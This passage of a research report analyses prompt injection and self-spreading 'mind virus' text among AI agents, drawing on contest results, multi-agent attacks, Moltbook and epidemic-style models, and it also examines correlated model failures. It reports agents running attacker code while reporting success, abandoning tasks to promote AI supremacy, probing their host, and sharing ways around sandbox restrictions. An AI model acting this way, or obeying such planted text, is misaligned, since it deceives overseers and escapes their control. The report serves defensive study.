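The contest also shows why an attacker who has found a way past a well-defended agent may need little extra effort to attack weaker ones, even in a varied collection of agents. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

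Defences have improved since. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that clever attackers in the company's first contest, in 2024, could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and that models have become substantially more robust. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026, so those tests could no longer distinguish good defences from better ones. In a challenge reported by Willison (2026), 2,000 people sent one agent 6,000 emails and failed to make it reveal a secret. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%. But the challenge tested only one agent, which had explicit rules against revealing secrets or obeying commands in emails.

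Not every operator uses a well-defended model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports break rates for 24 models in a November 2026 contest, ranging from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This contest is not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but the gap between the strongest and weakest models had clearly not closed. A new agent may therefore add far more or far less to the attack surface depending on which model its operator chooses.

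### Attacks that pass between agents

The contest rounds above tested agents one at a time, but Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked teams of agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They used three open-source frameworks for linking agents, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from OpenAI and Google. Typically, a coordinating agent assigned work to others that could browse the web, read files or run code. A user asked the team to look at a web page or file that an attacker had prepared. The attack counted as successful if the team tried to run the attacker's program, which the researchers intercepted at that point. They ran each combination of framework, model, request and attack ten times.

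Ordinary prompt injection, tested with three known templates, worked at most 1% of the time. An attack through a web page that imitated the messages agents use to coordinate their work succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, averaged over models. (The separate figures for each model imply somewhat higher averages, from 49% to 77%.) The coordinator had no good way to detect that a report from one of its own agents originated in text written by an outsider.

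The contrast is sharpest for GPT-4o. Teams built on it never ran harmful code when a user openly asked them to, but the disguised attack got them to run it between 58% and 90% of the time, depending on the framework. A model's refusals therefore do not reliably predict what a team built on it will do.

An agent's refusal did not reliably protect its team either. In one run, an agent declined to write a malicious program, another wrote one with a note warning people not to run it, and a third ran it. In several others, an agent recognised that the code was malicious and put a warning in it, but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered the code to be run. One team ran a malicious file without an attacker directing it to. It had described a harmless file, then explored the same folder and found the malicious one.

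This is good evidence that handovers between agents give attackers a way in, but much weaker evidence that larger teams are more dangerous. Triedman and colleagues did not vary the number of agents or compare a team with a single agent that had all the team's rights. The models they tested date from 2024, and the attacks' success rate ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the model and framework. Newer models may be much better at questioning what other agents tell them, but the contests with single agents do not test that.

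*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by security engineers at Trail of Bits, demonstrates such attacks and similarly treats the flow of control between agents as a new dimension of the attack surface. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* points out that defences at the edge of a system do not inspect messages between the agents inside it. In the office example, a filter on incoming email would never check the calendar agent's request for a deposit.

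### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026, thousands of people connected their own agents to one another in public. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent continuously on a user's computer and links it to messaging services. They posted and commented on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), an OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by installing a "skill", a text file of instructions. The agent then fetches another file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows the steps in it.

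Anyone who controlled that file could try to instruct every agent that fetches it. Each new member increases the damage an attacker could do from that one server, but adds hardly any new places worth attacking. A count of entry points would therefore miss this growth in the attack surface.

Neither the Moltbook network nor the OpenClaw software was very secure. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of the network, cites a Reuters report from 2 February that the security firm Wiz had found a big security hole in it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists insecure default settings and excessive privileges among seven core risks, and points to a registered vulnerability in versions before 2026.1.29. Insecure defaults make attacks easier and excessive privileges make them more damaging, so both increase the risk that each installed agent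 adds.

Moltbook's agents also read many instructions from one another. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) summarises a study by Manik and Wang of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They found language that urged readers to act in 18.4% of the posts. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) explains that they identified this language using a list of words, so the figure is not a count of attacks and could include friendly invitations to try a new tool. It also does not measure whether any agent obeyed. Other agents were especially likely to enforce norms in their replies to such posts, so some readers may have resisted.

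The same review describes how Wang and colleagues tested 131 threatening skills from OpenClaw's public registry and found critical vulnerabilities when agents processed requests, read outside content, used tools and retrieved memories. This is stronger evidence of exploitable entry points than the count of posts, but the skills were chosen because they were threatening, and the test does not show how often users install them.

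### Whether size dilutes an attack

One objection is that most connections are useless to an attacker. On Moltbook, for example, 14,490 agents could form about 105 million pairs, but Manik and Wang's data contained only 5,712 comments. Even if every comment had linked a different pair, that would be fewer than one pair in 18,000. Comment counts leave out agents that read a post without replying, but the formula for pairs still vastly overstates how much the agents interacted.

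A connection is dangerous only if an attacker can influence the sender, the receiver will act on the message, and the receiver has permissions worth abusing. If each condition holds independently for one connection in ten, one connection in a thousand is exploitable. Ten fully connected agents would probably have no exploitable connections, while a hundred would have about five. These conditions greatly reduce the estimated number of dangerous connections, but among fully connected agents that number still grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

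Connections grow more slowly if operators connect large groups more sparsely. If each agent has five contacts regardless of group size, ten agents have 25 connections and a hundred have 250, so connections grow only in proportion to the number of agents. This seems more plausible for most workplaces than every agent talking to every other. It fits less well where agents share a document store or a public forum.

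A larger population of agents might also dilute an attack, since each agent would be less likely to see it. Suppose 100 agents each write one post a day and read 50 at random. Each has a 50% chance of seeing an attacker's post, so about 50 agents see it. With 10,000 agents, each agent's chance falls to 0.5%, but about 50 agents still see it. Dilution protects any particular agent and could defeat an attack that needs a majority, but it gives little protection against an attack that needs only one agent with a payment tool.

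Direct evidence for dilution is scarce. *When Alignment Becomes an Attack Surface* is a research proposal, written in 2025 for a fellowship application, and reports no experiments. It predicts the opposite of dilution, that prompt injection will be harder to guard against in larger networks.

The relevant simulations give the objection limited support. *Agent Smith* (2024), which studied planted images that agents pass to one another, found that a larger group could slow an attack that began with one agent but did not stop it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) found that attacks tended to spread more efficiently, relative to population size, in larger simulated societies. Both studies tested older models and used text or images designed to pass from agent to agent, so they provide little evidence about an attack that stops at the first agent it reaches.

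## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

Most of the attacks described so far end once an agent or team has done what the attacker wanted. Planted text can do more lasting damage if it also instructs agents to copy it. Suppose the web page about lighthouses contains an instruction to add a lemon cake recipe to the summary and repeat the instruction underneath. If the agent saves its summary in a shared folder, the next agent to read it may add the recipe and the instruction to its own work, and a third may copy them from there, even though the attacker wrote only one page.

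The text spreads only if an agent reads it, obeys it and writes it somewhere that other agents will read. An agent that obeys but cannot send messages or edit shared files does not pass the text on. One that can do both may pass it on many times, particularly if it has saved the request in its own memory.

### The reproduction number

Whether such a text dies out depends on its reproduction number (*R*), a measure from epidemiology. It is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises:

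*R* = contacts before clean-up × chance of transmission per contact

If a compromised agent reaches 20 others before somebody cleans it up, and each has a 4% chance of being compromised by the text, it compromises 0.8 others on average, so *R* is 0.8. Those compromise another 0.64, and so on. The expected total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

With a 6% chance, *R* is 1.2 and each generation tends to be larger than the last. An outbreak that starts with one agent will still die out by luck, while it is small, about two times in three. If it takes hold and every agent is equally likely to meet every other, the share *z* of agents that it eventually reaches satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), which gives about 31%. The equation assumes that an agent cannot catch the same text again after clean-up.

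The number of agents does not appear in the formula for *R*. With *R* at 0.8, one break-in leads to about five compromised agents, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. With *R* at 1.2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 3,100 agents in the smaller population and 3.1 million in the larger. Population size therefore limits how much damage an outbreak can do, but it affects whether the outbreak takes hold only if agents in larger populations also have more contacts. An outbreak also takes longer to spread through a larger population. At 20% growth per generation, a thousandfold increase in population size adds about 38 generations.

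Memory and clean-up matter much more. Suppose a compromised agent interacts with two new agents a day and has a 6% chance of passing the text to each.

| Days until clean-up | Contacts | *R* | Result of one break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 1.1 agents on average |
| 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 agents on average |
| 10 | 20 | 1.2 | 31% of the population, if it takes hold |
| 20 | 40 | 2.4 | 88% of the population, if it takes hold |

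An agent whose memory is cleared each evening is in the first row even if nobody is monitoring it, but one that saves the text to memory stays compromised until someone finds it.

The earlier formula for independent breaches also doesn't hold when compromises spread. With *R* at 0.8, each agent that an attacker breaches directly leads to four more breaches on average, so the expected number of breaches is five times *n* × *p*. These breaches come in clusters, so a single direct breach might be enough to cause a catastrophe that requires five.

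The 4% in the example is close to some measured rates for ordinary prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material that agents read succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts on three GPT-5.6 models. At the highest of these rates, *R* would pass 1 at 27 contacts. But the rates come from OpenAI's test environments and do not measure how often real attacks succeed. Spreading a self-copying text is also harder than ordinary injection, because the agent must both obey the text and pass it on.

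### Why hubs matter

The examples so far give every agent the same number of contacts. Suppose that nine agents in ten have 10 contacts and the tenth has 110. The average is still 20, but 55% of all contacts lead to one of the well-connected agents, or hubs. An agent that catches the text through a contact therefore has, on average, 0.55 × 110 + 0.45 × 10 = 65 contacts. With a 4% chance of transmission per contact, *R* is 2.6 instead of 0.8.

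In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that an infinitely large network may have no threshold if a few members have enormous numbers of connections, so even a tiny chance of transmission can sustain an outbreak. Real networks are finite and do have a threshold, but it can fall as the network grows and its most connected members gain more connections. This is one way a larger population could be more dangerous in itself.

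Hubs are also an obvious place for defenders to start. If operators in the example made only the hubs immune, each remaining agent would have 4.5 contacts that could catch the text, and *R* would fall from 2.6 to 0.18. Making a random tenth of the agents immune would lower *R* only to about 2.3. For AI agents, the hub might be a shared document or a server, like the one that supplies instructions to Moltbook's members.

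### The experiments of 2024

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a worm named after one that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It spread between email assistants that save incoming messages and look up relevant ones when drafting a reply. According to Schneier on Security (2024), a planted email containing instructions could enter an assistant's database, turn up in a later search and cause the assistant to include private data in its reply. The reply could then carry the instructions into the recipient's database.

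*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results from an updated version of the study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, *R* would reach 1 once a compromised assistant had sent five messages to uncompromised ones. In a test over 20 hops between assistants, the text kept copying itself and carrying out its harmful task nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

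The study *Agent Smith* simulated up to a million agents that talked in random pairs and kept images in memory. Planting one doctored image in one agent's memory was enough to start an outbreak that grew exponentially. All the agents ran on the same model, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest.

Later work has moved from email assistants to agents that can do much more. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies text that passes between agent platforms. It reports that letting an agent read can be more dangerous than letting it write, contrary to a common assumption in computer security.

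### Six agents and a love of whales

In the 2024 experiments, the memory systems stored incoming material word for word, so the agents needed little persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that one agent persuades another to adopt and pass on.

Their first experiment used teams of six agents working on a shared software project. One agent had the idea in its standing instructions from the start and could only send messages. The other five had coding tasks, shared files and private memory files. In one layout, the first agent could message all the others. In the second, it could reach only one, which could then reach the rest. After each agent had taken 30 turns, the researchers counted it as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

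Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless. The harmful ones were the supremacy of AI over humans and the global dominance of one country, for which the researchers tried China, Germany and the United States. To find effective wordings, the researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and kept the versions that spread best.

When the first agent could message all the others, the idea of AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The harmless ideas spread much more widely, although DeepSeek's agents failed to record the one about AI welfare, apparently because they weren't capable enough.

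In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales and started designing software to translate their calls. In another, Gemini agents abandoned their tasks to promote AI supremacy, wrote manifestos and changed files so that the idea would persist. In one of the 20 trials, agents probed the cloud system that hosted them. None of the trials caused harm outside the test.

The ideas did much worse in the second layout, because the agent in the middle usually failed to pass them on. This matters because a single agent in the first layout could infect all five others by itself, which gives a high reproduction number for the first generation but little evidence about the second generation. However, the researchers had bred their wordings in the first layout, so wordings bred for two hops might have done better.

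### Longer chains

Papadopoulos and colleagues then bred wordings for that purpose. In the second experiment, each infected agent talked to one new agent. The software then wiped the conversation, leaving only the agents' files, and paired any newly infected agents with the next batch. This design measures the chance of transmission separately at each hop. If that chance is *p*, an outbreak can grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others.

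Some ideas survived ten hops, but many became diluted as agents retold them. A campaign for AI rights turned into a vague practice of treating the next agent as real. A message about American dominance became a concern for the stability of the agents' Linux computers. Instructions to copy the text word for word reduced this drift.

Instructions to take a particular action spread more steadily. The researchers tried four, ranging from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files, and all four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. How often they spread depended heavily on where an agent saved them. Each agent had a "soul" file, modelled on OpenClaw's, which the software added to its standing instructions whenever it started. Agents that saved the text there infected the next agent 55% of the time, so the number of infected agents would grow if each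 contacted two others. Agents that saved it in an ordinary file infected the next agent 17% of the time, so each would need to contact six. They usually failed because they never brought the subject up.

General ability again predicted resistance poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the agent that began with the text in its soul file refused to spread it and warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Agents with a task spread the text less, mostly because the work distracted them.

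The researchers also ran each of the four instructions through 20 hops, with 20 conversations at each hop, and all four survived. For two of them, nearly all the surviving copies matched the original. The other two accumulated changes, and in a separate test of 50 conversations per version, some of the altered versions infected more agents than the originals. Successful changes included a softer tone and an endorsement from a named agent. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers deleted every file except the soul file between hops, but it shows that selection can make a text spread better without anyone directing it.

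### What a short warning does

The most effective defence was a paragraph in an agent's soul file. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and included an instruction to refuse any request that the agent was also supposed to pass on. The four action instructions then stopped spreading completely. Some agents with the warning also persuaded infected agents to delete the self-spreading text.

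Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to breed versions that would overcome the warning. In more than 150 attempts over 15 generations against Claude Haiku 4.5, no version got past the first hop. The warning is hard to evade because it describes the clear instruction that a text needs in order to spread. Agents are less likely to be alarmed by a subtler text, but they are also less likely to pass it on.

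Stopping an outbreak does not require every agent to be immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, the reproduction number falls from *R* to (1 − *v*) × *R*, so an outbreak cannot grow once *v* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. With a 55% chance of transmission and ten contacts, *R* would be 5.5, and about 82% of agents would need protection. One firm can easily arrange this among its own agents, but it is much harder across thousands of operators.

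### Influence without an instruction

Warning agents against self-spreading requests would not help if the messages contained no such requests. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller et al., 2026) tested whether a preference can pass between agents that never mention it. The researchers relied on some language models' associations between unrelated things. In one small model, for example, a liking for the number 613 goes with a liking for lions. The researchers told the first of six agents to favour a number and share its enthusiasm for it. The agents then talked in a chain, and the researchers asked each one for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal associated with the number.

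With the most effective number, the first agent named lions about 1,386 times as often as the model normally did, and the sixth named them 9.4 times as often. Random numbers also had an effect, so part of the increase came from talking about numbers at all. The chosen numbers still had a statistically significant effect on the sixth agent, compared with random numbers, for three of ten animals.

The effect on honesty was much smaller. In chains of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the first agent more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. On a test of common misconceptions, the gap in accuracy between the two conditions was 1 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. An influence that shrinks at every step cannot sustain an outbreak. Weckbecker and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest where one hub talks directly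 to many agents, but they tested only chains. The associations also differ between models, so a number that works on one may have no effect on another.

### OpenAI's report and cases outside the laboratory

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had followed "self-replicating prompt injections". CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI found them in June while training GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. GPT-Red's explicit goal was to make a model repeat the planted text where others might read it, and it succeeded through email, files and workplace chat. The vulnerable models included GPT-5.5 and one based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

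The report shows that fairly recent models can copy such text, but it gives no rate from which to calculate *R*. OpenAI had seen no real-world case, and *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that the effects stayed within simulated tools. OpenAI now trains its models on these attacks and expects future models to resist them better. This may well help, since OpenAI had earlier reported that one class of direct attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol after similar training.

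An agent can also pass instructions to its own future self. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had to summarise its progress on long tasks before its working memory was cleared. In one training run, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing text that resembled an attempt to override the model's rules. No outsider had planted this text, and at least one of the instructions changed what the model did next.

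There appears to be no confirmed case of self-copying text sustaining itself among agents outside a laboratory. The headline of 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停* suggests that OpenAI's models may have secretly planted such text across the web, but the article's evidence is a disputed television remark and an OpenAI report about training environments.

Moltbook would have been a natural place for an outbreak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 of its posts, after removing a spam campaign, and found roughly 2,000 attempts by about 400 authors to create self-spreading content. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the activity. A few other agents obeyed and reposted the message, but they don't seem to have spread it to any others, and activity ended soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. A mock religion called Crustafarianism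 lasted slightly longer, possibly because humans took an interest in it.

The researchers also built a private copy of Moltbook but could not produce a post that spread beyond the first agent by persuasion alone. Agents treated social media posts as untrustworthy, and those that adopted the message weakened it when they reposted it. This supports the idea that a crowded forum can protect its members, at least against text that spreads only when agents retell it.

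In other incidents, agents chose to cooperate, which is a different process. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages posted over six weeks under 3,700 names. Ideas may also have spread among such agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson points to agents that justified continuing an attack by noting that their peers were doing it, but adds that these agents may already have been misbehaving when they found one another.

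### Whether larger populations breed stronger variants

Papadopoulos and colleagues judge mind viruses (text that spreads itself from agent to agent) to be a real but currently limited risk. Creating one takes considerable effort, and it may fail on another model or in another setting. Attackers also often have easier options: they can flood a forum like Moltbook with posts, and in a coding team, controlling one agent may already give them access to the shared machine. A mind virus is more useful when the agent with valuable permissions is several hops from any agent an outsider can reach, as it might be inside a large company.

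The verdict seems right for the populations tested, but it is less secure for much larger ones. Each 20-hop experiment involved at most 400 conversations. If one copy in a million contained a change that defeated the warning, an experiment of that size would almost certainly miss it, but ten million copies would include about ten with such a change. The failure of 150 deliberate attempts is also limited evidence, because even if the attempts had been independent, it would be compatible with a success rate of up to 2%. Anderson suspects that the kinds of ideas that would emerge and spread among working agents are hard to simulate in a laboratory.

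But a text that spreads badly has few chances to improve. With *R* at 0.8, each break-in produces five compromised agents on average, and with *R* at 0.4 it produces 1.7. Halving the number of contacts therefore cuts the opportunities for a stronger variant by two-thirds, and faster clean-up has the same effect. The number of agents does matter here, because ten times as many agents with the same rate of break-ins would produce ten times as many copies. Defenders can also adapt. A developer that notices a new variant can add a warning to every agent it controls within hours.

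A variant that nobody noticed in time could be very hard to remove. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once a large share of agents carry a text, operators have to reset most of them at once, or the remaining carriers will reinfect the others. In a similar case, OpenAI's agents had improvised a message board to share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI accidentally wiped it while repairing the server, and the agents later rebuilt it. OpenAI controlled every agent involved, but if the agents belonged to thousands of different operators, nobody would have the authority to reset them all.

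## When many systems fail together

Agents can fail at the same time even if they never interact. If a thousand of them run on the same model, one flaw in that model puts all of them at risk. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or an environment.

### The same average with a different worst case

In the earlier example, 1,000 systems each had a 0.1% yearly chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure in a year was 63% if they failed independently, but only 0.1% if they always failed together. The expected number of failures is one per year in both cases, so the average doesn't show the difference.

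Most real systems lie in between. Suppose a tenth of each system's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty update, and the rest comes from its own circumstances. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. The shared cause then has a 0.01% chance of occurring each year, and each system has a 0.09% chance of failing on its own. The chance of at least one failure among 1,000 systems in a year is 1 − 0.9999 × 0.9991^1000, or about 59%.

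| Share of each system's risk that is common to all | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | practically zero |
| 10% | 59% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 39% | 0.05% |
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Making systems more alike therefore lowers the risk if one failure is enough for a catastrophe, but raises it if a catastrophe requires many. Completely dependent systems all fail together, so they have a 0.1% chance of reaching any threshold up to 1,000 failures. Independent systems have a 0.4% chance of five or more failures, a 0.06% chance of six or more, and about a 1 in 9 million chance of ten or more. In this example, independent systems are safer if a catastrophe requires at least six failures.

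The benefit of sameness is hard to obtain, however, because the systems would have to share about 99% of their risk to bring the chance of at least one failure down to 1%. Copies of one model at different firms, with different permissions and supervisors, are unlikely to come close. But sharing even a tenth of the risk is enough to raise the chance of total failure from practically zero to 1 in 10,000.

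Adding systems does not make the shared failure more likely. With 10,000 systems instead of 1,000, its probability is still 0.01% a year, but ten times as many systems fail when it happens.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance company Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, about a twentieth of the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

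The machines failed together because they all relied on one supplier and installed its update automatically. There was no attacker, and no computer infected another. Macs and Linux machines kept working. The product was a safeguard that probably made each computer safer on an ordinary day, but it also exposed millions of them to the same fault.

AI agents can depend on a supplier in much the same way. When a developer changes a model on its own servers, the change affects every customer whose agents use that version.

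### The monoculture debate

Security researchers argued about this kind of dependence two decades earlier, when nearly all personal computers ran Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) accepted that spare machines protect against random faults. But spares are little use if an attack can reach every machine with the same flaw, as the Nimda and Slammer worms had recently shown. They recommended using a variety of computers and operating systems to protect against such attacks. The trade association that published their report had criticised Microsoft during its antitrust case, although it states that the researchers reached their conclusions independently.

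A product's popularity can also raise the risk to each machine that runs it. Freedom to Tinker (2004) argued that common products attract more attackers and that infections spread faster among their users. This weakens the case for running identical systems even where one breach is fatal, because the example above assumed that having many copies does not make a system more likely to fail.

Critics replied that Microsoft's real problem was bad software. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) pointed out that the web server Apache ran more sites than Microsoft's IIS, yet no comparable worm had hit it. Others objected to diversity as the remedy. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Gartenberg argued that a business with several operating systems takes on the flaws and security costs of each one. A reply printed with a column by Geer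 added that companies standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining their equipment.

Gartenberg and Geer can both be right, because Gartenberg's objection concerns the number of incidents and Geer's argument concerns the size of the worst one. Suppose every operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that disables all the machines running it. A firm with 1,000 machines on one system has a 10% chance of losing all of them. If it splits them equally between two systems with independent flaws, it has a 19% chance of at least one outage but only a 1% chance of losing everything. It loses 100 machines a year on average either way. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, described the same trade-off, in which variety lowers the risk of a single catastrophic failure but adds attack surface and more points that can fail.

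The split protects the firm only if its machines do separate jobs. If breaking into any one machine gives an attacker access to the firm's money, the 19% matters most, and variety has made the firm less safe.

Schneier, one of the 2003 authors, still considered monocultures dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he concluded that protecting the existing infrastructure mattered even more than diversity. Diversity may also be harder to achieve with AI, because two models from different companies may not have independent flaws.

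### Copies of one model

Copies of one model can behave very similarly, even though each has its own instructions and history. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started work on a shared game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents were told only to build something impressive. More than half built either a program that simulates rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

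A duplicated name does little harm, but the same tendency can overload a shared resource. Anthropic also had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. People overload ticket websites too, so this could have happened without identical models, but a more varied group might have included a few agents that waited or proposed taking turns.

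Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

A shared environment can matter as much as a shared model. Anderson suggests that something in an environment many agents use, such as a developer's central code repository, could make them all misbehave at once. This could happen even if the model had no lasting hidden goal and the agents sent each other no signals, so tests for such a goal would miss the danger.

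A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much independent judgement a group contains:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of members and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model, which makes ten copies equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten different models were still equivalent to only about 2.2.

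### Models from different companies

Models also share errors outside forecasting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

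Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them was correct, but an applicant rejected by mistake had few other employers to try.

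Larger panels do not solve the problem of correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6 independent votes.

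Comparing systems two at a time can also miss the worst case. Suppose systems A and B each fail on half of all days, independently, and C fails on the days when A and B both fail or both work. Any two of the three look independent, but all three fail together on a quarter of days. If C instead failed only when exactly one of A and B failed, every pair would look just as independent, but the three would never fail together.

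Real models may also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of them predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the difference to a common cause that pairwise correlations cannot capture. But 17 problems is a small sample, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of them, which would make every model appear to fail.

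The newest of these studies tested whether choosing a checker from another model family makes shared errors rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 models from five families and counted how often two of them accepted the same false claim. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, that happens with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

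Two models that each err on 10% of false claims would both err on 1% of them if their errors were uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), and on 4.2% if *ρ* were 0.36.

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a different way of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy mattered more than family, so switching to a less accurate checker from another company could easily make things worse. An operator may also have no warning, because agreement on a shared mistake looks just like successful confirmation, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out.

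Choosing models for their measured differences may reduce shared failures more than using models from more companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models construct their answers to open-ended prompts and then assembled varied groups of five. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, a small but real improvement on the 12.7 from equally capable groups.

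### Whether difficulty explains the shared errors

Models might fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, but accounted for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

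Their second experiment complicates the result. They had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a mistake shared by all the models made the question look hard. OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when analysed alone, but the correlation among them reappeared when they added models from other companies. Shared mistakes are therefore hardest to detect when all the models being tested make them.

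Kohli's study partly avoids this circularity because it measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each question. Difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions, and no more than about a third in any of the finer analyses. But the study counted the human majority's answer as correct, so some of the shared errors could reflect the panel following a different convention about language.

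The reason models fail together matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the risk of a mass failure. An attack that defeats every model does as much damage whether it is exceptionally clever or exploits a shared quirk in their training. But buying models from more suppliers will not help against a problem that is hard for all of them.

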